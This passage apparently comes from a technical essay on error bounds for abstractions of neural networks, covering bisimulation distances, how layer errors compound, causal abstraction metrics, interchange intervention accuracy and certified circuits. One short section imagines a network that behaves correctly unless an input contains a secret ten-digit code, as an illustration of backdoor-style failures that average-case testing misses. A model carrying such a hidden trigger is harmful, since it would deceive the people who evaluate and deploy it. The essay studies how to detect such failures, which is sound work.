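|---|---|---|
| Choice between them | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| One after the other | 0.0975 | 0.083 |
| In parallel, moving together | 0.0975 | 0.088 |
| In parallel, taking turns | 0.0975 | 0.080 |
| Sum of the two distances | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Gebler and colleagues prove that these bounds are tight, so no smaller function of the parts' distances would be correct for all processes.

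### Why does recursion need a weaker property?

Now take a single component and run it n times in a row. If it is at distance d from its replacement, the two repeated systems can be at distance

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

without a discount, the same formula as for n steps of an ε-bisimulation. For d = 0.001 this is 0.01 after ten runs and 0.63 after a thousand. A non-expansive operator with only one part may never increase the distance, so repetition already breaks the rule at n = 2.

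The failure occurs partly because the definition counts a repeated component's distance only once. Using a component at distance 0.001 ten times in a row can produce a distance of 0.01, but the definition counts only 0.001. Ten different components in a row, each at distance 0.001, can produce the same distance of 0.01, but the definition counts all ten, which add up to 0.01.

Gebler and colleagues therefore propose uniform continuity as the basic requirement. For any positive tolerance on the distance between whole systems, there must be a positive tolerance on the distances between their corresponding parts that guarantees it, whatever the parts are. Most of the operators they study meet a stricter condition, Lipschitz continuity, under which the distance between the whole systems is at most a constant K times the sum of the distances between their corresponding parts. The table gives a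 valid K for each operator.

| Operator | K without a discount | K with a discount |
|---|---|---|
| n runs in a row | n | n |
| n copies in parallel | n | n |
| Parallel copies, where copying stops with probability p each time | 1/p | 1/(1 − (1 − p)λ²) |
| Endless runs in a row | None | 1/(1 − λ) |
| Endlessly many parallel copies | None | 1/(1 − λ²) |

Without a discount, endless repetition is not even uniformly continuous; the endless copier is a counterexample. With λ = 0.9, K is 10 for a component run endlessly in sequence, so components 0.001 apart give systems at most 0.01 apart.

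One operator is uniformly continuous under a discount but not Lipschitz continuous. It models the fork operation, which splits one process into two. Ten rounds of forking produce 1,024 processes, and if each has a 0.001 chance of differing from its counterpart, the chance that at least one differs is 0.64. The error has grown by a factor of about 640, and further rounds allow even larger factors, so no single Lipschitz constant K bounds them all. The discount makes the operator uniformly continuous because late forks count for so little.

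Gebler and Tini (2014), in *Fixed-point Characterization of Compositionality Properties of Probabilistic Processes Combinators*, turn this counting into a general method. For each component x, they count how many copies m(x) the system creates as it runs. If the system makes no choices of its own, and each component is at distance e(x) from its replacement, the distance between the whole systems is at most

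1 − product over x of (1 − e(x))^m(x)

For systems that make random choices, they weight the copies by how likely the system is to create them. They exclude operators that test the value of a component's probability, because no such rule can hold for those operators. Suppose an operator raises an alarm only if a component succeeds with probability at least 0.95. Lowering that probability from 0.95 to 0.949999 changes the component very little but removes the alarm.

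The calculation also works in reverse. Gebler and colleagues use it on a network protocol to derive requirements for individual components from a requirement on the whole. For example, if 24 different components run in a row, keeping each within 0.0043 of its replacement is enough to keep the total distance at or below 0.1.

### Two laws for a series of layers

When two processes run in sequence in a process calculus, the second starts in the same state whatever the first one did. A network layer, however, takes the previous layer's output as its input, so it can magnify an error in that output.

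Let L₁ to Lₙ be the original layers and H₁ to Hₙ their replacements. Let eₖ be the largest distance between the outputs of Lₖ and Hₖ on the same input, and let Δₖ be the distance between the original and the simplified network's activations after k layers. Both networks receive the same input, so Δ₀ = 0.

Now consider a mixed run, which uses the replacements for the first k − 1 layers and the original for layer k. By the triangle inequality, Δₖ is at most the sum of two distances:

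- From the original run to the mixed run. Both pass through Lₖ, but their inputs to it are Δₖ₋₁ apart.
- From the mixed run to the simplified run. Both have the same input to layer k, but one uses Lₖ and the other Hₖ, so they end at most eₖ apart.

In total variation, passing two distributions through the same layer never increases the distance between them. The first distance is therefore at most Δₖ₋₁, and over the whole network the errors add:

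Δₙ ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

For 24 layers with an error of 0.01 each, the total error is at most 0.24. A coupling argument like the one for ε-bisimulation lowers this bound to 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 0.21.

Jensen-Shannon errors add for the same reason, but their sum is a poor bound when failures are rare. A layer that should give a certain output but fails with probability 0.01 has a Jensen-Shannon error of 0.071. Over 24 such layers the errors add up to 1.70, although the distance can never exceed 1. If each failure is visible and independent, the actual distance is 0.34. Adding the errors in total variation and converting the result at the end gives a better bound.

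For deterministic layers with real-valued activations, the total variation law is correct but useless, because even the smallest difference in output counts as 1. A metric on activations avoids this, but now a layer can stretch differences. If Kₖ is the Lipschitz constant of layer k, the first distance is at most Kₖ · Δₖ₋₁, so

Δₖ ≤ Kₖ · Δₖ₋₁ + eₖ

Applying this layer by layer gives

Δₙ ≤ sum over k of eₖ · Kₖ₊₁ · Kₖ₊₂ · … · Kₙ

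The bound multiplies each layer's error by the product of the Lipschitz constants of all later layers. The same formula holds for random layers if both the errors and the Lipschitz constants use the Kantorovich distance. The table gives the bound when every layer has an error of 0.01 and the same Lipschitz constant.

| Lipschitz constant | 12 layers | 24 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
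| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 9.6 |
| 1.5 | 2.6 | 337 | 5.7 million |

Some networks reach these bounds exactly. Suppose every layer multiplies its input by 1.5, and every replacement does the same and then adds 0.01. For an input of 0, the original network outputs 0 after 24 layers, while the simplified one outputs about 337.

When the constant K is below 1, the bound never exceeds e/(1 − K), which is 0.1 in the first row. The rounded model of the room stays within a fixed tolerance for the same reason, and the simulation function for that pair can be used to prove this.

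The constant also determines which layers need the most accurate replacements. When it is 1.5, the first four of the 24 layers contribute about 80% of the bound. When it is 0.9, they contribute less than 5%, because later layers shrink the errors from those four.

### When is the product too pessimistic?

An error grows by the full product only if every layer stretches it as much as that layer can. But a layer may stretch errors only in certain directions, which may not be the ones the previous layer stretched.

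Suppose the odd layers double the first of two activations and halve the second, while the even layers do the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so for 24 layers with an error of 0.01 each, the formula gives an error limit of about 168,000. But any two consecutive layers cancel exactly, so an error at most doubles before it reaches the output, and the true limit is 0.36. In general, we can replace the product of the later constants with the Lipschitz constant of the later layers taken together, which is never larger, but we then have to analyse all those layers at once.

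Errors can also point in different directions. If no layer changes the size of a difference, and the 24 errors reach the output at right angles to each other, they combine to 0.01 × √24, or about 0.05, instead of 0.24. Random, unrelated errors behave similarly on average. Systematic errors, such as those from replacements that are always slightly too high, still add up in full.

Residual connections, which most modern language models use, can make differences grow instead of shrink. They add a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + f(x), and its Lipschitz constant can be as large as 1 plus that of f. Even if f shrinks every difference to a tenth of its size, the layer's constant may be 1.1, and the bound for 24 layers is then 0.88.

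### Whose activations, and whose constants?

The mixed run above had replacements first and an original layer at the end. We can also do it the other way round, with k − 1 original layers followed by the replacement Hₖ. This gives a law of the same form, but it needs different measurements:

| Mixed run | Where to measure each layer's error | Whose Lipschitz constants |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements, then an original layer | Activations of the simplified network | The original's |
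| Original layers, then a replacement | Activations of the original network | The replacements' |

Researchers usually measure a replacement's accuracy on activations from the original network. These measurements bound the total error only if the replacements themselves don't amplify differences in their inputs too much. A replacement can match a layer perfectly on ordinary activations and still change its output sharply when those activations change slightly.

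If the high-level model has its own variables, only the version with original layers first is available. Layer k's error is then the distance between τ(Lₖ(a)) and Hₖ(τ(a)), and an error from an earlier layer exists only as a difference between high-level values. The bound depends on how much the high-level model magnifies these differences and does not include the low-level layers' constants. However, a low-level layer that separates activations that τ merged will produce a large error at that step.

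### A distance that never grows along a run

The Lipschitz constant of a layer depends on the metric, so we could look for a metric in which no layer has a constant above 1. The bisimilarity distance is such a metric. By its defining equation, the distance between two states with the same label is λ times the Kantorovich distance between their next-step distributions, and states with different labels are already as far apart as possible. Without a discount, a step therefore never increases the distance, however violent the dynamics. (With a discount it can grow by a factor of up to 1/λ per step, or 12.5 over 24 steps when λ = 0.9.)

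This does not make the errors disappear. Take the network whose 24 layers each multiply by 1.5, and define a behavioural distance in the same way, but without a limit of 1. After the last layer, the distance between two activations is their ordinary difference. At earlier layers, it is the distance between the activations they lead to. Every layer now has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so the errors simply add. But an error of 0.01 no longer has the same size everywhere:

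| Layer where the error occurs | Ordinary distance | Behavioural distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 112 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 1.3 |
| 24 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The 24 behavioural errors still add up to 337. The distances at early layers now include the stretching that was previously in the constants. If we cap distances at 1, as the bisimilarity distance does, an error of 0.01 in any of the first 12 layers counts as the maximum distance.

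The behavioural distance has an advantage when later layers affect some directions more than others. It ignores differences that have no later effect, and it takes account of layers that cancel, so it gives 0.36 for the network that alternately doubles and halves. But measuring an error at layer 3 requires knowing all the layers after it. If an engineer changes layer 20, the errors of the first 19 layers may change, even though those layers and their replacements stay the same. Ordinary distances and Lipschitz constants are cruder, but they let engineers check each layer separately.

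### Two exact links that make an inexact chain

Both laws assume that each layer depends only on the one before it. In a causal model, a variable may also depend directly on variables in layers further back, and then the overall error may be above zero even when each individual error is zero. Zennaro and colleagues prove this for all four of their measures with a low-level model in which X influences Y, Y influences Z, and X influences Z directly. The high-level model has the same variables but lacks the direct arrow from X to Z.

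An example needs only three bits, X, Y and Z. In the low-level model, X is a fair coin toss, Y copies X, and Z is the exclusive-or of X and Y. In the high-level model, X and Y work the same way, but Z is a fair coin toss whatever Y is.

| Test | Low-level result | High-level result | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set X, read Y | Y equals X | Y equals X | 0 |
| Set Y, read Z | Fair coin | Fair coin | 0 |
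| Set X, read Z | Always 0 | Fair coin | 0.56 |
| Set X and Y, read Z | 0 if they match, 1 if not | Fair coin | 0.56 |

The links from X to Y and from Y to Z both have zero error, yet the high-level model is wrong about how X affects Z. It is also wrong when nobody intervenes, since Z is then always 0 in the low-level model.

This happens because the first two tests take place under different conditions. When an experimenter sets Y, Y stops copying X. X is still a fair coin but is now unrelated to Y, so Z looks like a fair coin too. When the experimenter sets X instead, Y copies X, and the two always cancel in Z. The high-level rule for Z averages over X, which is correct only while X and Y are independent, and the model's link from X to Y makes them dependent.

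Zennaro and colleagues prove a similar result for two causes of one effect. The running example can illustrate it if a and b are fair coins and x is their exclusive-or. A high-level model could treat x as a fair coin toss that ignores both inputs. This model gives the right distribution for x when an experimenter sets only a or only b. Setting both reveals the error, because x is then fixed in the low-level model but still random in the high-level one.

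### Testing each variable against all its parents

The remedy for both examples is to set all of a variable's direct causes at once and then compare the variable. In the three-bit example, this means setting X and Y together and reading Z, as in the last row of the table.

The parents have to include those in the low-level model. Zennaro and colleagues define their parental assessment set using parents from the high-level graph, where Z's only parent is Y. That set therefore contains only the two tests with zero error, so the whole abstraction gets a perfect score. Their causal and complete sets reveal the problem because both include the test that sets X and reads Z.

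Testing against all parents works because, in the definition that Rischel and Weichwald use, a causal model's kernels determine the result of every intervention. Each kernel gives a variable's distribution for each setting of its parents. Two models with the same variables and the same kernels therefore agree on every intervention.

When the kernels differ slightly, the law for layers gives a bound. List the variables with causes before effects, and treat the list of all values so far as the current state. Each kernel adds one more value to the list, like a layer that passes on everything it receives. Let e(v) be the largest total variation distance between the two models' kernels for v, over all settings of the variables that are parents of v in either model. Under any intervention, the two models' distributions over all variables then differ by at most

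sum of e(v) over the variables v that nobody sets

In the three-bit example, e(X) and e(Y) are 0 and e(Z) is 0.5. When an experimenter sets X, the bound is 0.5, which is also the true total variation distance.

Zennaro and colleagues see the two failures of composition as the main obstacle to using a smaller assessment set, because researchers can't work out the error of a combined intervention from the errors of its parts. The sum over parents avoids this obstacle if an upper bound is enough. In the running example, an experimenter can leave each of four bits alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, so there are 81 possible interventions. Testing against parents takes eight comparisons: one each for a and b, four for x and two for y.

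The saving depends on variables having few parents. A bit with 20 binary parents needs more than a million comparisons, and a neuron with hundreds of real-valued inputs can only be tested on a sample. If the abstraction map merges low-level values, the comparison must also cover every combination of low-level values in the parents' clusters. This comparison is a numerical version of the condition that mechanism-level abstraction imposes exactly.

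With a metric on real values, each arrow has its own Lipschitz constant, and an error can reach the output by several paths. We multiply the constants along each path and add the products. A residual layer has two paths, one through f and one around it, so its constant can be 1 plus that of f.

### Replacing many layers at once

Both laws describe worst cases, so the error that builds up in a particular trained network has to be measured. Gross and colleagues (2024) build proofs about a network's performance from mechanistic explanations, and the error those explanations leave unexplained compounds in the proofs. Anthropic's work on circuit tracing (2025) replaces many layers at once, which lets researchers measure how faithful the combined replacement is.

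Testing replacements one at a time can miss the most serious failures. Suppose two layers both pass a number on unchanged, and the input is 1. The replacement for layer 1 adds 0.01. The replacement for layer 2 is exact for inputs up to 1, the largest value in the data used to build it, but returns 0 for anything larger. Each replacement alone causes an error of at most 0.01, but using both gives an output of 0 instead of 1.

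| Layers replaced | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 1 only | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Layer 2 only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

The separate errors add up to 0.01, but the combined error is 1. This is consistent with the layer law. If researchers test layer 2 on the original network's activations, they need the replacement's Lipschitz constant to bound the combined error, and a function that jumps from 1 to 0 has no finite Lipschitz constant. If they test it on the simplified network's activations instead, they find an error of 1.01 at that layer.

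Replacing the layers in order and recording the error after each one also helps show how errors accumulate. If each layer introduces an error of 0.01, totals of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.030 suggest that the errors only add, while totals of 0.010, 0.021 and 0.033 suggest that each layer also magnifies the earlier error by about 1.1. The two patterns are hard to tell apart after three layers, but after 48 the totals are 0.48 and 9.6. A good match over a few layers is weak evidence about a deep network unless researchers know how the error grows.

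## Does a small causal abstraction error bound what a network does?

Suppose an engineer wants to know how often a network will give a dangerous answer, and has a high-level model that never gives one. A small abstraction error between the two limits the network's behaviour only under certain conditions:

- The abstraction map preserves the answer. There must be a set A of high-level states such that the network's answer is dangerous exactly when τ sends its state into A.
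- The error is a worst case over inputs and interventions, or an average over the same mixture of cases that the network will meet in use.
- The situation in question is among the contexts and allowed interventions that the error covers.

If all of these hold and the error e is a total variation distance, the probability of a dangerous answer differs between the two models by at most e. The high-level model never gives a dangerous answer, so the network gives one with probability at most e.

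In practice, a small causal abstraction error can fail to bound even how often a network answers correctly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* uses an output map that keeps only the network's most probable answer, so a network that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 looks the same as one that gives it 0.99. If users sample answers from the network's probabilities, the first network is wrong almost half the time, although its abstraction error may be 0.

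### From an error to a probability

Rischel and Weichwald's error is a Jensen-Shannon distance, so the engineer has to convert it. Pinsker's inequality says that, in natural logarithms, the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖M) is at least twice the squared total variation distance between P and M. Let M be the even mixture of P and Q. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of D(P‖M) and D(Q‖M), and P and Q are each half as far from M as they are from each other. If t is the total variation distance between P and Q, the divergence is therefore at least 2(t/2)² = t²/2, or t²/(2 ln 2) in bits. Writing J for the Jensen-Shannon distance in bits, we get

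t ≤ √(2 ln 2) · J ≈ 1.18 · J

With natural logarithms the factor is √2, or about 1.41.

For one noisy stage, J is 0.160, so the bound is 0.19, while the true value is 0.05. The bound is loosest for rare failures. A system that fails once in a million runs is at a distance of 0.0007 from one that never fails, so the bound is about 800 times the true failure rate. But no smaller constant would be correct for all distributions, because the bound is almost exact for some. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.55, it is 0.050, almost exactly the true value.

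When the high-level model predicts a single outcome with certainty, as most algorithms proposed for networks do, we can avoid the loss by solving the exact formula, J² = h(e/2) − h(e)/2, for the failure probability e. For J = 0.160, this gives the true value of 0.05.

When the error is the average of a metric over contexts, Markov's inequality converts it into a bound on the probability of a large error. If the average is α, the probability that a context has an error of β or more is at most α/β, because those contexts alone contribute at least β times their probability to the average.

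| Error of the noisy stages | What it bounds | Bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon, one stage: 0.160 | Probability that its output is wrong | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Jensen-Shannon, both stages: 0.225 | Probability that any bit is wrong | 0.26 | 0.0975 |
| Average number of wrong bits: 0.145 | Probability of at least one wrong bit | 0.145 | 0.0975 |
| Average number of wrong bits: 0.145 | Probability of two wrong bits | 0.0725 | 0.0475 |

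A worst-case metric error of α gives a non-probabilistic guarantee. As with approximate simulation, the low-level system is safe if every high-level outcome is more than α away from every unsafe outcome.

### Perfect scores without content

An abstraction can have zero error because it leaves out everything it could get wrong. Zennaro and colleagues imagine a laboratory simplifying its model of smoking, tar deposits and lung cancer. A model that keeps smoking and a health index has an interventional consistency error of about 0.385. A singleton model has an error of 0 by definition but carries no information, so choosing the abstraction with the lowest error would select the singleton.

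The same thing happens if we merge both values of every bit in the running example. There is then only one high-level state, so both routes round the square lead to it. The error is 0 whether the stages flip 5% or 50% of the time, and it gives a bound only for an event that always happens.

Interventional information loss does penalise the empty model, because it compares results at the low level. From a merged value of x, the empty model can only give 0 and 1 a probability of ½ each, while the real stage gives the correct value with probability 0.95. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions is 0.45.

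A metric can also ignore the output even when the model includes it. If stage 2 always inverts x but the metric counts only errors in x, the average error is 0.05 although y is wrong 95% of the time. Giving y a small weight helps only a little. If a wrong output adds w to the error, the output is wrong with probability at most α/w when the average error is α. With w = 0.01, the output could always be wrong even at an average error of 0.01. Anyone who wants to bound output errors should therefore check w.

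### Failures that an average hides

A small average error on random inputs does not bound a network's error on inputs that a user chooses. Suppose a network follows its high-level algorithm perfectly unless the input contains a particular ten-digit code. If every test input contains a random ten-digit number, the code appears on average once in ten billion tests, so the average error is practically 0. But someone who knows the code can make the network fail every time.

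Sampling adds another gap because researchers only estimate the average error. If 10,000 random tests all pass, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.0003. At that rate, a network that answers ten million questions a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. A small bound on the worst-case error would rule out both problems, but random sampling cannot establish one over a very large set of inputs.

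### An abstraction that is exact until the inputs change

The set of inputs matters even when the error is an exact worst case. Take a low-level model with two input bits, X₁ and X₂. X₃ copies X₁, X₄ copies X₂, and the output X₅ copies X₃, so X₂ has no effect on the output. Suppose the only allowed inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The high-level model is a chain in which Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂. The abstraction map sets Y₁ to X₂, Y₂ to X₃ and Y₃ to X₅. This map attributes the output to the wrong input, but the abstraction is exact. The two models agree on both allowed inputs, and they still agree when an experimenter sets Y₂ by setting X₃. On the new input (1, 0), however, the high-level model predicts 0 and the real output is 1.

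The abstraction predicts correctly on the inputs it was meant for, where X₁ = X₂, so one could object that it only needs to come with that condition. But people study a network's mechanisms partly to predict what it will do on inputs they have not tried, and an explanation based on the wrong cause is no use for that.

I think each position is right about a different claim. The abstraction gives a sound bound on behaviour, but only for the allowed inputs. No measurement on those inputs could extend the bound, because we can always construct another low-level model that behaves identically on them and differently elsewhere. The abstraction is still wrong about the mechanism, and the step-by-step test from bisimulation shows this if it covers all four input patterns. X₃ depends on X₁, so no rule that uses only X₂ can predict it on every pattern.

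### What does interchange intervention accuracy bound?

If a network has an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.99, its output disagrees with the high-level model's on 1% of the activation swaps in the test distribution. The accuracy directly guarantees only this disagreement rate, which applies to runs with overwritten activations.

Ordinary runs count toward the score only through self-swaps, in which the base and the source are the same input. If a share s of the tests are self-swaps on ordinary inputs, the network and the algorithm disagree on at most (1 − accuracy)/s of ordinary inputs. In the shapes task of Geiger and colleagues, with 81 inputs and one source per test, s is 1/81. An accuracy of 0.99 then allows disagreement on up to 81% of ordinary inputs, and an accuracy of 0.999 allows up to 8%. Researchers should therefore separately report the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs,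 which is easy to measure.

Most researchers hope a high accuracy shows that the network computes its answer the way the algorithm does. Whether it shows this depends on how they choose what to swap. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that networks often spread a variable over overlapping directions instead of storing it in particular neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function φ that turns a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. They apply φ, swap some of the coordinates, apply the inverse of φ and run the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search, the standard method, trains φ so that the outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's predictions.

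### Maps that fit any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, if φ may be any invertible function, an alignment with perfect accuracy exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
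- The network's layers can be matched to the order in which the algorithm computes its variables.
- The network solves the task.

This works roughly because every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so φ can act as a lookup table that identifies the input and writes the algorithm's intermediate value into one coordinate. Swapping that coordinate usually creates a combination that no input produces, and the inverse of φ can map this combination to any activations that lead to the desired output. So φ carries out the algorithm, and the network only needs to have distinct activations for each input and be able to produce every output.

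The experiments compare three kinds of map. An identity map swaps individual neurons, a linear map first rotates or reflects the activations, and a non-linear map is a small invertible neural network. The first task was the shapes task with lists of numbers in place of shapes. The researchers trained networks with three layers of 16 neurons until they were more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, alignment with the expected algorithm was much worse in the third layer, which suggests that the relevant variables are easiest to find in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, alignment was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer showed where the variables were easiest to find. On untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map still reached an accuracy above 80%.

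An algorithm that copies the first item before computing the answer scored only about 50% with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small for this algorithm.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each prompt introduces two people and says that one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and then chooses one. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect for models with random weights. Training made the fit worse for the two smallest models.

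In these results, an untrained model that cannot name the recipient still has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, so a perfect score does not guarantee that a model can do the task. This score is possible only if the tests never swap an input with itself on prompts the model gets wrong. Because φ is invertible, such a swap leaves the activations unchanged whichever φ is used, so the model would give its usual wrong answer and fail the test.

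The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map fitted the model almost perfectly throughout training, even before that step. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's but was sometimes higher, so a linear map may also learn part of the task.

The paper concludes that causal abstraction is not enough for understanding networks without an assumption about how they encode information. Researchers who have reason to expect linear encoding may restrict φ to linear maps. Others have to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no accepted principle for doing so. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, and the paper describes the construction as a form of extreme overfitting. In practice, the learned maps worked on new test examples, but their accuracy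 was low when the test prompts used different names from the training prompts. Testing a map on inputs unlike its training data is therefore one of the better checks available.

### Which maps should count?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defines what it means for a system to implement an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps, and the right class depends on what we want the explanation to do. Putnam and Searle raised a similar difficulty decades ago when they argued that, on naive theories, the claim that a physical system implements a computation is trivial. The theorem about alignment maps shows that requiring a match in causal structure does not solve this problem by itself, though many expected it to.

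The paper also lists conditions for part of a system to represent something: the part must carry information about it, the system must use that information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent it. An untrained model may carry information about which name came first, but it does not use that information successfully, so I would not count the Pythia result as representation. These conditions do not give a numerical bound.

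Some evidence supports permitting only linear maps. In the shapes task, rotating the activations was enough to reveal the expected algorithm. According to the same paper, nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do use such encodings.

*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps are not safe either. Suppose a language model chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural, and we add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose also that the alignment map uses a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb.

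Suppose a singular subject has the value −0.5 in the verb direction, and the model writes "are" when that value is above 0. The base sentence is about a man and the source sentence is about a woman. Swapping the halfway coordinate adds 1, which is half of the difference in gender, to the value in the verb direction. The value rises to 0.5, so the model writes "are". The swap itself created this connection between gender and the verb, although the test appears to show that the subject's gender controls the verb.

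In this construction, a swap between two sentences about women would expose the error. The swap leaves the verb direction unchanged, so the model writes "is" where the invented rule predicts "are". As with the untrained models, swaps that should change nothing are a useful part of the test.

The paper reports finding such features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. It concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Researchers also disagree about swaps that use directions the network normally ignores. Makelov and colleagues (2024) called the results illusions, while Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions is not a problem in itself. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact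 match shows only that two models agree under interventions, not where the low-level model represents each high-level variable.

### What if the environment shifts?

An abstraction may also become inaccurate when the distribution of the background variables changes. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* calls this distribution the environment, and trains an abstraction map for the worst environment within a chosen radius of the one in the data. The radius is measured with a version of the Kantorovich distance that averages squared distances. Increasing it from 0 to infinity moves the method from trusting the data completely to requiring the abstraction to work in every environment.

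The paper gives two guarantees for abstraction maps that multiply the low-level state by a matrix T. One is that, if extreme background values are rare enough, a large enough radius includes the true environment with any desired probability. The radius needed shrinks slowly as the sample grows. With six variables, halving it takes about 64 times as much data.

The other guarantee bounds the error. For a single intervention, and with errors expressed as root mean squares, it amounts to

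error after the shift ≤ error on the data + ε_H + ‖T‖ · ε_L

where ε_H and ε_L are the radii for the high-level and low-level environments, and ‖T‖ is the Lipschitz constant of T. This is the triangle inequality again. Suppose the error on the data is 0.1 and both radii are 0.2. If T averages 100 sensor readings, ‖T‖ is 0.1 and the error stays at or below 0.32. If T adds them up, ‖T‖ is 10 and the bound is 2.3.

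A bound on the root mean square error also limits how often large errors occur. With a bound of 0.32, errors of 3.2 or more have probability at most 0.01. However, the formula adds the shift directly to each variable and does not pass it through the model's mechanisms. If a shift in one variable grows as it affects others, the radius must cover the larger change.

The researchers added noise to the data and compared robust maps with maps from other methods. On simple linear models with little noise, an ordinary map was slightly more accurate, but it became worse than the robust one as the noise increased. On a non-linear model of lung cancer, the robust map was better even without added noise. The table shows the average error in three harder tests. The "theoretical radius" comes from the guarantee above, and the "best radius" performed best in that setting.

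| Test | Ordinary map | Robust, theoretical radius | Robust, best radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery manufacturing, noisy data | 320 | 297 | 268 |
| Coloured digits, noisy images | 22,201 | 215 | 48 |
| Linear lung cancer model, some interventions mismatched | 306 | 459 | 304 |

The improvement on coloured digits is very large, and the best radius also did far better than every competing method when the images were rotated. The battery results are less clear, with standard deviations of about 150. In the last row, the theoretical radius made the map much worse than an ordinary one, and the best radius helped by less than 1%. That test changed which interventions correspond to which, and the guarantee does not cover such changes. The results for the best radius are also optimistic, because a user would have to choose a radius before seeing the shift. The method currently requires a known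 causal graph and translation of interventions, which researchers studying a large network seldom have.

### Certifying a whole region of inputs

Neural network verification tools can prove a bound for every input in a continuous region, including untested ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applies these tools to circuits, which are parts of a network that are supposed to account for some behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by replacing all activations outside it with other values, which is called patching, and comparing the circuit's output with the full network's.

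Their guarantee for inputs fixes the patched values and requires that, for every input z in small regions around chosen examples,

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ

Hadad and colleagues' guarantee for patching keeps the examples fixed and lets the patched values vary over all those that inputs in a region could produce. To check either of their guarantees, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and pass it to a verifier, much as Xiang and Shao do for compressed networks.

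The network and the circuit each output a score for every possible answer, and their scores for the same answer differ by at most the tolerance δ. If the network's highest score leads the next by more than 2δ, the same answer must also score highest in the circuit.

Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with circuits that they had checked only on sampled inputs. They found 100 circuits of each kind for each of four image tasks.

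| Task | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole region | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits hold over the whole region because the search keeps only circuits that pass. Most of the sampled circuits fail, though adding a few components is usually enough to fix them. Similarly, when the researchers patched with zeros or average activations, between 33% and 63% of the circuits held for the full range of patched values. I think this is strong evidence that agreement on sampled inputs is a poor guide to agreement on nearby inputs, at least in small image networks.

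A certified circuit can still be uninformative, because the whole network is a perfect circuit for itself. Hadad and colleagues therefore look for circuits that are as small as possible. Their basic method removes one component at a time and keeps each removal that the verifier accepts. The method can stop too early, because removing two components together may be harmless even when removing either one alone is not. They prove that this cannot happen if adding components to a circuit never breaks the guarantee, and they identify two conditions that ensure it never does. One is that the patching region contains the input region. The other is that any combination of activations from different inputs in the patching region could be produced by a single input in that region.

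Small certified circuits need not be unique either. In one of their examples, six components receive two bits, x₁ and x₂, and the exclusive-or of all six outputs always equals x₂. One component computes x₂ directly and is a perfect circuit on its own. A component that computes x₁ and one that computes the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂ also form a perfect circuit, because x₁ cancels. By my calculation, the output also stays correct for both circuits when the components outside the circuit are patched with their activations from any single other input. Both circuits therefore give a correct bound on the output for every input, although they describe different computations.

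Other certified abstractions keep the whole network but simplify its units. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) replaces curved activation functions with straight segments. It proves that the worst-case error over an input region is at most a weighted sum of the individual units' errors. An optimiser adds segments where they reduce this bound most, and the verifier accounts for the remaining error. The result bounds the original network's outputs, but the simplified network has the same units and is not a higher-level explanation.

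Scale is the main obstacle for all these methods. Exact verification is NP-hard in general, and *FAME* (2026) notes that it does not scale to large networks. Approximate verifiers are faster but may fail to prove a bound that is true. Hadad and colleagues list their method's dependence on verifiers as a limitation, because current verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. For those models, researchers still rely mostly on sampled swaps and learned alignment maps, which provide no worst-case bound.
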